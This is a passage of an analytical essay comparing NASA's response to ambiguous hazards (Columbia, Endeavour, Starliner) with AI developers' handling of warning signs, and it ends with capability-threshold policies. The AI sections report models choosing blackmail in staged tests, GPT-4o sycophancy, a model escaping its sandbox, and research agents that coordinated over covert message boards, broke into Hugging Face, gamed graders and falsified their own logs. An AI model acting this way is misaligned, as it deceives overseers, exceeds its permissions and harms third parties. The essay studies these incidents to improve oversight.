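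Most studies of rapid response teams compare a hospital before and after it introduced one, and many found large benefits. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* describes a hospital where unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions. At Bellomo's hospital in Melbourne, cardiac arrests fell by 65 percent and inpatient deaths by 25 percent. Other before-and-after studies found no benefit.

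MERIT's results are a reason to distrust such comparisons. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly between the baseline and study periods across all its hospitals combined, with and without teams. A hospital that introduced a team during those months and looked only at its own figures could have credited the team with an improvement that was happening anyway.

A study in Montpellier, France, had a better design because it also followed three neighboring hospitals that did not introduce a team. Boris Jung and colleagues (2016), in *French Intensive Care Society, International congress*, reported on 137,251 admissions. Unexpected deaths in the hospital with the team fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000, while the other three had no significant change. They estimated that the team saved 1.5 lives a week. But the study did not assign the team to a hospital at random, and finding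 a significant change in one hospital but not in the others does not by itself establish that the changes differed.

A systematic review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, considered nearly 5,000 studies of such services and found only two randomized trials that met its standards, MERIT and a trial by Priestley and colleagues. In the Priestley trial, nurses ran a 24-hour service that supported and taught ward staff, and fewer patients died in hospital, although stays tended to be longer. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*, a later review, reports that Cochrane judged the evidence inconclusive. It also cites a study which found that a combined measure of serious events, including cardiac arrests, fell after hospitals across the Netherlands introduced rapid response systems.

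Judging by all the studies, a modest benefit is more likely than not, but the weakest study designs produced the most dramatic results. Roberto and colleagues could fairly say that some hospitals had seen large falls in cardiac arrests. But the only trial that had by then randomly assigned hospitals to use the teams they describe, published the year before, had found no clear effect.

### How much unnecessary calls cost

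The share of calls to a rapid response team that are false alarms is hard to measure, because when a patient recovers after a call, nobody can observe whether the same patient would have recovered without it. Counting the calls that led to no treatment would help a little, but those calls can still be useful, since a team that examines a patient and finds nothing wrong has answered the nurse's question.

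In the MERIT trial, hospitals with teams made 5.6 more calls per 1,000 admissions than those without. At a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, the minimum size in the trial, that is about 112 extra calls a year, or roughly two a week. Assuming each call takes a doctor and a nurse half an hour, the extra calls would take the pair about 56 hours a year.

The hospitals with teams also had 0.55 fewer serious events per 1,000 admissions. If the teams caused that difference, staff made about ten extra calls for each event they prevented, which would be well worth the time at half an hour per call. If the difference was due to chance, the extra calls prevented nothing that the researchers measured. The data are consistent with both explanations, so the case for the teams depends partly on how little time a call takes.

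That estimate leaves out other drawbacks. A doctor who leaves intensive care to answer a call can't treat patients there, and ward staff may learn to wait for the team instead of treating patients themselves. The estimate also covers six months of a new program, before staff had time to tire of needless calls.

### Inspecting shuttles after Columbia

After Columbia, NASA developed a boom with cameras and lasers that a shuttle's robotic arm could use to inspect the heat shield. The seven astronauts on STS-118, the shuttle Endeavour's August 2007 flight to the space station, followed what had become a routine. According to NASA's summary of the mission, they scanned the front edges of the wings with the boom the day after launch. The next day the commander, Scott Kelly, turned Endeavour through a backflip near the station so that the crew there could photograph its underside. After leaving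 the station, the astronauts inspected the wings and nose again in case something had hit the shuttle in orbit.

Bob Page, Bob White and Rodney Rocha each asked for pictures of Columbia and did not get them. By 2007, engineers no longer had to ask, because the crew took pictures of the shuttle as part of the flight plan, before anyone knew whether it was damaged.

The Mission Management Team also worked differently. More than 200 engineers joined its decisive meeting on STS-118 by phone, and its chairman, John Shannon, polled each of the NASA centers involved. In 2003 the managers had heard a three-minute summary of the foam analysis without slides. In 2007 they received several large documents covering flight history, test results and predicted heating during re-entry, according to *MMT confirm* (Bergin, 2007). When someone asked Shannon whether the amount of data overwhelmed him, he said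 that it didn't and that he loved it.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia before NASA retired it in 2011, and every crew returned safely. It is hard to tell from this record whether the inspections saved anyone. NASA had lost one shuttle to foam in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about an 82 percent chance of completing another 22 flights without losing a shuttle to foam, even with no improvements. NASA also changed the foam on the tank, so even a much longer safe record could not have shown how much the inspections contributed.

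### The gouge in Endeavour

Endeavour's flight shows that an investigation can end with a decision to do nothing. A piece of foam came off the tank 58 seconds after launch, bounced off a metal strut and hit the tiles on the shuttle's belly. Tariq Malik reported in *No Heat Shield Repair Required for Shuttle Endeavour* (Space.com, 2007) that the foam weighed about a third of an ounce. The block used to simulate Columbia's foam weighed 80 times as much.

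Photographs taken during Endeavour's backflip revealed the damage on 10 August. Managers first asked what they would do if the shuttle had to land in an emergency. Shannon told collectSPACE that they assumed the gouge went all the way through the tile and agreed unanimously that the shuttle could return without a repair. At the time, he also thought a repair was unlikely.

NASA investigated anyway. On 12 August the crew scanned the spot with the boom's laser and found a pit 3.5 inches long that went through the 1.12-inch-thick tile to the felt underneath. Engineers on the ground used the scan to reproduce the damage precisely in real tiles. They tested these tiles in an arc jet, a furnace that blasts material with air as hot and fast as a shuttle meets on re-entry, and ran computer models of the same heating.

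Shannon began preparing a repair before these results were ready. He told Spaceflight Now that he was "not comfortable" waiting for the analysts' final answer.

The computer model predicted that the aluminum under the gouge would get about 40 degrees hotter than normal and stay below its 350-degree limit. In the furnace, the hot air carved a groove behind the pit but did not reach the denser bottom layer of the tile, Spaceflight Now reported. The location also helped, because two ribs of the shuttle's frame crossed directly above the pit and could draw heat away. Managers postponed the decision so there would be time for more analysis, even though the damaged area had stayed 50 degrees below the required temperature, according to *Arc Jet testing on tile damage encouraging* (Bergin, 2007).

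On 16 August the Mission Management Team decided against a repair. Everyone agreed that the crew was not in danger, but the engineering organization at Johnson Space Center, to which Rocha had sent his request in 2003, thought it would be "prudent" to fill the gouge and saw no reason why a repair would do further damage. Other staff worried about data from one furnace test that looked wrong, perhaps because of a faulty setup.

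The disagreement was about the risk of the repair. Two astronauts would have worked beneath the shuttle at the end of the arm and boom, painting the tile and then filling it with a heat-resistant paste. Nobody had tried the paste in space, and the astronauts might have been hurt or knocked another tile. Shannon argued that they should not be exposed to that risk when the existing damage was acceptable. He told reporters about the dissent himself, so the engineers who lost the argument had at least been heard.

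Endeavour landed on 21 August. That day Damaris Sarria Toepel, who worked on the shuttle, wrote in her blog post *STS-118 returns to KSC safely* that a photograph of the gouge appeared to show no further damage from re-entry. This is better evidence than the landing alone, because a shuttle can come close to a burn-through and still land safely, as Atlantis probably did in 1988.

The gouge was therefore a false alarm, and Endeavour would almost certainly have landed just as safely without the investigation. The inspection and tests took many engineers several days and the crew a few hours, but managers learned which kind of damage they had while they could still do something about it. The repairs on the ground also cost less than managers had feared. They had prepared for a worst case of 12 weeks, but the shuttle needed only ordinary tile replacement.

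Managers still used past flights as evidence. NASASpaceflight's *Tile damage less of a concern ahead of Focused Inspection* (2007) describes their interest in STS-26, a 1988 flight that had returned safely with damage in nearly the same place. Unlike the managers who had compared Columbia's foam with the piece lost on STS-112, they checked their comparison by testing a copy of the gouge.

### Starliner's thrusters

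Endeavour's engineers could answer their question before the shuttle had to land. In 2024, NASA faced a threat that was still ambiguous after months of work. Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the space station, launched on 5 June with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. It was the capsule's first flight with a crew and was planned to last eight to 14 days.

On the way to the station, five of the small thrusters that steer Starliner failed, and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to move and turn in every direction. The crew and Mission Control recovered four of the five, and the capsule docked. It also leaked helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters.

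Engineers spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and found that a Teflon part swelled when it overheated, blocking the flow of propellant. They could not work out how much the crew could use the thrusters before the problem came back, and The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) quotes Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, as saying "we just don't know." The thrusters had to keep Starliner pointed correctly during the engine firing that would drop it out of orbit, so a failure then could be disastrous.

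Boeing had said on 2 August that it was confident in the capsule. Russ DeLoach, NASA's head of safety, said he was trying to combat "organizational silence," in which people keep their worries to themselves, and accepted that hearing everyone out would slow the decision. He recalled that when people were asked whether they had enough data to decide, most wanted more work done.

On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner home empty. Wilmore and Williams would stay on the station and return in a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule. Mark Nappi, who ran Boeing's program, told his staff in an e-mail quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that this was "not the decision we had hoped for." Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on 7 September.

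NASA could be cautious in 2024 because it had another spacecraft. It was choosing between a doubtful capsule and a longer stay on a station with food and air. Columbia's managers would have had to launch a second crew in a hurry. The 2024 decision is therefore not evidence of how NASA would act today if caution were dangerous or the only alternative were untried.

### What the safe landing showed

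After Starliner returned without Wilmore and Williams, some people were inclined to think the two could have been aboard. NASA officials agreed that none of the faults on the way down would have prevented a safe return, but Steve Stich, who managed the program, still thought that bringing the spacecraft back without them was the right decision.

He had good reason, because one landing provides very little information about a small risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in August engineers thought the thrusters were equally likely to give the crew a 1 in 20 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The safe landing would lower the probability of the 1 in 20 case only from 50 percent to about 49 percent, since even a capsule that dangerous would land safely 19 times out of 20.

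Before the landing, the average risk in this example was about 1 in 40. Most people would accept some months of delay to avoid that risk, and the later landing does not change what was reasonable on 24 August. The flight also differed from one with people aboard, because controllers had simplified the capsule's departure from the station and disabled software that shut down thrusters when they seemed to malfunction.

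On the way down, two of the suspect thrusters got hotter than expected but kept working, and another thruster, on the crew capsule itself, failed. In 2024 NASA said that a backup had taken over with no loss of performance. In the investigation NASA published in 2026, the investigators pointed out that the capsule then had no backup left, and that losing the remaining thruster would have killed any crew, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The two accounts agree on the facts but differ in framing, as did the "resilient" and "vulnerable" descriptions of near misses in the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues.

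That failure does not prove NASA's reasoning right either. The thruster had a different design from the ones that worried engineers in August, and investigators suspect corrosion, not swollen Teflon. The failure shows that Starliner was less reliable than anyone had demonstrated, but NASA had made its decision for other reasons.

A few more weeks of tests in August 2024 would probably not have resolved the doubts about Starliner's thrusters, because engineers needed about two more years to explain the trouble. In September 2026 NASA announced that heat combined with features of the thrusters' design had caused it. Boeing has altered the part of the craft that houses the thrusters and will redesign their valves before another crew flies, which NASA plans for 2028. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives January 2027 as the date for an uncrewed test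 flight before then.

Wilmore and Williams spent 286 days in space, and two other astronauts lost their seats on the Crew Dragon flight that brought the pair back. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, put the cost of the episode to the government at about $200 million. Caution accounts for only part of that cost, because the faulty thrusters would have needed investigation and repair even if the crew had come home in the capsule.

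### What investigators found behind the decision

NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 to investigate the flight and released its report a year later. The team interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. The report is much less flattering than NASA's account at the time.

In September 2024 Stich said that the discussions were tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting." One person told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings," and another said it was the ugliest environment they had worked in. Stich may have been describing the final discussions, while the others were describing an earlier stage. The interviews also took place after the event, when people who had lost arguments or reputations had reason to remember it bitterly.

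Some interviewees felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Columbia's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof. One person compared arguing against the program's managers to "pushing a rock uphill." According to SpaceQ (2026), the investigators also found that people saw leaders at NASA and Boeing as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent.

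NASA still reached a cautious decision despite the pressure. Many people kept asking for data, and senior officials outside the program made the final choice. An organization can reach a sound decision through a bad process, but relying on that again would be unwise, especially when no spare capsule is available.

The investigators were most critical of what happened before launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and ground tests before the first flight had suggested that they might overheat. Isaacman said that inquiries into those flights had often stopped before finding the cause, applied a fix, or accepted the fault as "an unexplained anomaly." Two decades after Columbia, NASA had again grown used to a fault it did not understand, and it agreed to fly astronauts without resolving the problem.

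Starliner's thruster problems would have been easiest to investigate in 2019 and 2022, when nobody was aboard and no landing date was approaching. Engineers could have taken as long as they needed, but they did not give the thrusters their full attention until two people were in orbit. NASA's rule requiring heat shield inspections had not led it to investigate every unclear fault.

NASA never declared Starliner's loss of control a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while the spacecraft was in orbit. This contributed to confusion among staff about who had the authority to decide and who was responsible for the risk, according to SpaceQ's account of the report for 2025 by the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said a prompt declaration would have "dramatically improved" communication about who would decide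 how to bring the crew home. Columbia's Debris Assessment Team had likewise worked without the Tiger Team status that NASA's procedures called for.

The panel recommended that NASA's rules require a prompt declaration after any anomaly that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. This requirement would have been easy to apply to Starliner, because everyone in Mission Control knew that the capsule had lost control. It would have been harder to apply on the second day of Columbia's flight, when the dispute was over whether the foam had affected safety at all.

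## How AI developers have handled unclear signs of dangerous behavior

Columbia's engineers and managers disagreed about what the foam had done to the wing, but they all accepted that it had hit the shuttle. With AI models, people often disagree about whether anything worrying has happened at all. One researcher may see a model's behavior as an early sign of danger while another sees it as a product of the test.

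OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of three occasions when its staff had to decide how to respond to something odd. In these accounts OpenAI is describing its own conduct, and they can't show whether it handles warnings better or worse than its competitors.

### The dispute over staged tests

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment," which describes tests of AI models acting on their own in invented situations. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of the post. Anthropic gave the models considerable freedom and obstructed their goals. Models from every major provider it tested chose harmful actions at least some of the time, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to a death. Anthropic attributed these choices to "deliberate strategic reasoning"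 and ruled out confusion or error. It said it knew of no such case in real use.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticized the wider field of research on *scheming*, in which a model would covertly and strategically pursue goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. In their view, the ape researchers saw too many human traits in the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and had no strong theory to test. Summerfield and colleagues urged researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

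Anthropic's phrase "deliberate strategic reasoning" is a good example of the language that worries critics. A model that writes out a plan for blackmail may be pursuing a goal, or it may be continuing a story whose setup made blackmail the obvious next step.

A defender of the tests could reply that a blackmail message does the same harm whichever explanation is right. Staged tests can also show that something is possible, as the foam shot at panel 8 did, even if they cannot show how often it will happen. But the engineers who fired that shot knew roughly how fast Columbia's foam had been moving and could copy the strike, while nobody knows how closely an invented scenario matches the situations a model will encounter in actual use.

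The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. A company deciding whether to let a model act without supervision needs to know whether the model could make harmful choices, and Anthropic's tests are good evidence that it could. Predicting how often it will make them, or determining whether it has lasting goals of its own, requires the controlled comparisons and theory that Summerfield and colleagues want.

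In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems during a test, so evidence of serious harmful behavior no longer comes only from invented scenarios. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

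In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

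Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It launched the update because of the users' reaction and later called that decision "the wrong call."

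The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

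Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, is more sympathetic, noting that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to say what is wrong with one, and that relying on a feeling seems risky when a company has hundreds of other signals to check.

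But the users' approval was weak evidence, because people tend to like being flattered. To use invented numbers, suppose the testers' remarks implied a 20 percent chance of a problem, and users would like a sound update 80 percent of the time and a sycophantic one 90 percent of the time. Their approval would then raise the chance of a problem to about 22 percent. OpenAI treated the approval as reassuring when it should have been neutral or slightly worrying. OpenAI does not make this argument, though it admits that its user trials lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

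Like Columbia's engineers, the testers had a well-founded worry but no measurement to support it. OpenAI had at least asked its testers for their opinion, and it kept watching after it released the model and reversed its decision within days. Columbia's managers could not reverse a re-entry. Still, restoring the old model could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

OpenAI's account also omits how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how many good updates the company would delay by acting on every such doubt. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over doubts like these, even when the measurements look good.

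### Pausing a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more cautious decision. The company had built a model to work on hard problems for very long periods without help, and had announced in about May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring.

Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them. The new model often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The rules of the public contest it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model got around the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

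This incident was ambiguous. The model had broken out of an environment that was supposed to contain it, and next time it might publish something secret. But it had received conflicting instructions, and its post contained a useful discovery that six later record-setting entries in the contest credited, so staff could have dismissed the incident as a mix-up that turned out well. In the terms of the near-miss experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, OpenAI treated it as a sign of vulnerability.

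After several incidents, OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It built new tests from those failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It then restored limited access.

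In one of those low-severity cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI's rating may be right, because the damage would have been limited. But a rating like this should depend on what the command could have done, since the timeout was luck.

This is the best example of an exploratory response among the three cases, but also the least detailed. OpenAI does not say who noticed the incidents, how many there were, or when the pause began and ended, so readers cannot work out how long the company took to react to the first one.

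### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff found evidence that the company's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to an unreleased research model that was taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards.

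The tests used *agents*, copies of a model that can run programs and work through many steps by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, using it as an improvised message board.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the dates on which its staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
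|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of the software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
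| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in internal systems | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence of a link to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, about six and a half weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

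OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios is harsher, writing that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also stresses that the company knew about the internet access in late May.

"Missed" describes the May sighting better than the June alert. In June, responders investigated, correctly identified the source, and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI does not say why. The test asked agents to attack software, so an alert about an apparent attack may have seemed normal, just as foam strikes seemed routine to NASA's managers. This is a guess, but the difficulty is a general one, because a test of dangerous skills produces many alarming signs even when it is going to plan.

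### A repair that missed the behavior

The response on 5 July was much more thorough. Staff found the weakness, fixed it, and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI thought it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But agents reached the internet again by a different route within about a day of the restart, and soon set up a new message board.

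Staff had fixed a fault in the software but had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for such faults. NASA did something similar after STS-7, when managers treated tile repairs as the answer to foam loss. In both cases, people made a real repair and could then record the problem as solved. This comparison is an inference, and OpenAI does not make it.

Information had also failed to reach the people who needed it. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it, or why communication between agents mattered, when they dealt with the outage in early July. Columbia's managers likewise did not know that the whole Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures.

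OpenAI had probably already built a tool that could have helped. By 20 July, it had been using its new monitor on the long-running model for several weeks. But its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work and largely left out research tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is plausible but generous, because the company expanded the system after learning what to look for.

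It is unclear whether stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the attack. OpenAI later found that training had made the research model more inclined to probe its surroundings, partly because it was sometimes rewarded when this succeeded, so a new test with the same model might have ended the same way. To prevent the break-in, staff would probably have had to ask why agents kept doing this and keep the tests closed until they knew.

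### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

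The reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the activity they studied took place between 7 and 13 July, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as the review period. According to METR, OpenAI had set the period to start on 26 June, but nearly all the records METR read were from 7 July or later.

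None of the seven questions in METR's agreement with OpenAI covered what the company's staff had noticed or decided. Earlier incidents during training, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope. The account of the May sighting, the June decision and the July restart therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements, even though an outside group investigated the same incident.

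OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had months to work and examined managers' decisions as well as the damage. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access," meaning the access given to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. METR itself wants deeper inquiries into the causes of such incidents and acknowledges that they could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's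 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The evidence supports that description, since models did serious unauthorized damage to another company's systems, but the investigation was not designed to test the prediction that there might not be another warning.

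### What the break-in adds to the dispute

The Hugging Face case offers support to both sides of the argument about staged tests. METR reports that agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. This behavior resembles what Anthropic described in 2025. The evidence also goes well beyond a single anecdote, because more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part once the attack was under way.

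The agents, however, were trying to get a passing score. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found many attempts to fool the automated grader but little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The attack is therefore weaker evidence of scheming against a model's developers than its scale might suggest.

The tasks also mattered. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

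Comparisons like these are closer to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for than a striking quotation from one agent is. They suggest the behavior depended strongly on circumstances, such as having an impossible task and a lot of time to work on it. This is only partly reassuring, because people will also give models impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI did.

The warning about over-reading applies to the investigation too. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it used AI models to read them. Those models made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR warns that some of its anecdotes may make the agents look more innocent or more impressive than they were.

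### How far the comparison with Columbia holds

Several differences between a damaged wing and a misbehaving model affect how an organization should respond. The points below are inferences from these cases, and neither OpenAI nor METR draws the comparison.

Investigating an AI model should usually be easier than inspecting Columbia's wing. NASA needed military help or a spacewalk to see the wing, whereas a developer can read its own records and run a model again. But developers can lose this access. By the time METR arrived, OpenAI had shut off access to the model behind most of the attack as a precaution, and neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it.

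Developers can also learn less than they expect from running a model again. OpenAI notes that its replays might not reproduce an unwanted action, because models behave partly at random and staff could not rebuild each situation exactly. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, it has about a 60 percent chance of completing ten runs without a problem. It would take 59 runs for that chance to fall below 5 percent. Even then, developers would have evidence only about the situation they tested.

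Unlike Columbia's wing, an AI system can also react to an inspection. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to alter the records of their own work because they expected an automated grader to read them. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the records it examined. All of these were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence when the system under investigation can change it.

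A clear photograph of a hole in panel 8 would have ended most of the argument at NASA. No single record can settle a similar argument about a model, since people can read the same transcript as evidence of a dangerous goal or of a badly designed task. But developers don't have to settle that question before acting. They can often establish from logs whether an agent has reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's staff knew in May that an agent had done so, which was enough to justify a closer look.

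Columbia's managers also knew when the shuttle was due to land, whereas nobody at OpenAI knew that the recovery window would close on 11 July. A difficult inquiry is easy to put off without a known deadline. The agents moved quickly, going from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, they read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords and other secrets within three hours of the first alert, before responders began to stop the tests.

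The easiest useful step is therefore different for an AI developer than it was for NASA. NASA could not pause a flight in orbit for long, but it could easily have taken pictures. A developer can pause a test almost at once but may need weeks to understand what happened. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a serious alert that it is a false alarm, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

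Pauses disrupt work, especially if alerts are frequent. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for the long-running model deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people's work less often. Those adjustments deserve scrutiny because each one may look reasonable when nothing bad has happened recently.

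## AI safety rules that act before danger is proved

Columbia's engineers had to show a "mandatory need" before managers would ask for pictures of the wing. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted rules meant to avoid this problem with AI models by applying some protections before anyone has shown that a danger exists. The evidence on these rules is the policies themselves and the decisions the companies made in 2025 and 2026, which can't show whether the rules prevented a disaster.

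### How a capability threshold works

A *capability threshold* is a model ability, defined in advance, that would make severe harm much more likely. The developer tests new models against the threshold and must apply safeguards to any that reach it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model would significantly increase existing risks of such harm, it is rated High, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. If a model would create a new kind of risk of such harm, it is rated Critical and needs safeguards even during development.

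A model is rated High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it could meaningfully help a "novice" with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

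These thresholds are based on what a model can do, so people can apply them without agreeing on whether it has goals of its own. They can also cover harm that has never happened. OpenAI notes that new risks may need significant safeguards before they have harmed anyone, whereas shuttle managers treated 112 flights without a foam disaster as a reason to do less.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

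Tests are often inconclusive, partly because no company can let novices try to build a real weapon. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required it to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

| What the tests establish | If someone must prove danger | If someone must rule danger out |
|---|---|---|
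| The model is well below the threshold | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| Nobody can tell | No extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |
| The model has reached the threshold | Extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |

The rules differ only when danger has been neither proved nor ruled out, which was the situation Columbia's engineers faced. The rules also give developers different incentives to test. A rule that requires proof of danger lets a developer with poor tests avoid extra safeguards, while a rule that requires danger to be ruled out makes that developer add safeguards to models that may not need them.

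No test can exclude every danger, so a rule that acts before danger is proved could end up applying to every model. Anthropic's rule did not, because the company ruled out the need for Claude Opus 4's safeguards on another model, Claude Sonnet 4, in its announcement of the Opus 4 decision, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and against theft by sophisticated non-state attackers.

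Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections while it was still studying whether the model needed them. The model's knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had improved, and the company could no longer clearly rule out the need as it had for every previous model. Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards before any model required them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

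Automated classifiers checked both users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of weapons information. They were meant to block help with long, multi-step projects, not single facts such as the formula for sarin.

Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. The limit lengthens the recovery window after a theft begins.

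The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless questions, but people could still use the model. Anthropic could also reverse the decision, and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It called the step proactive, although its own rule, as worded, seems to have required it given the uncertainty.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

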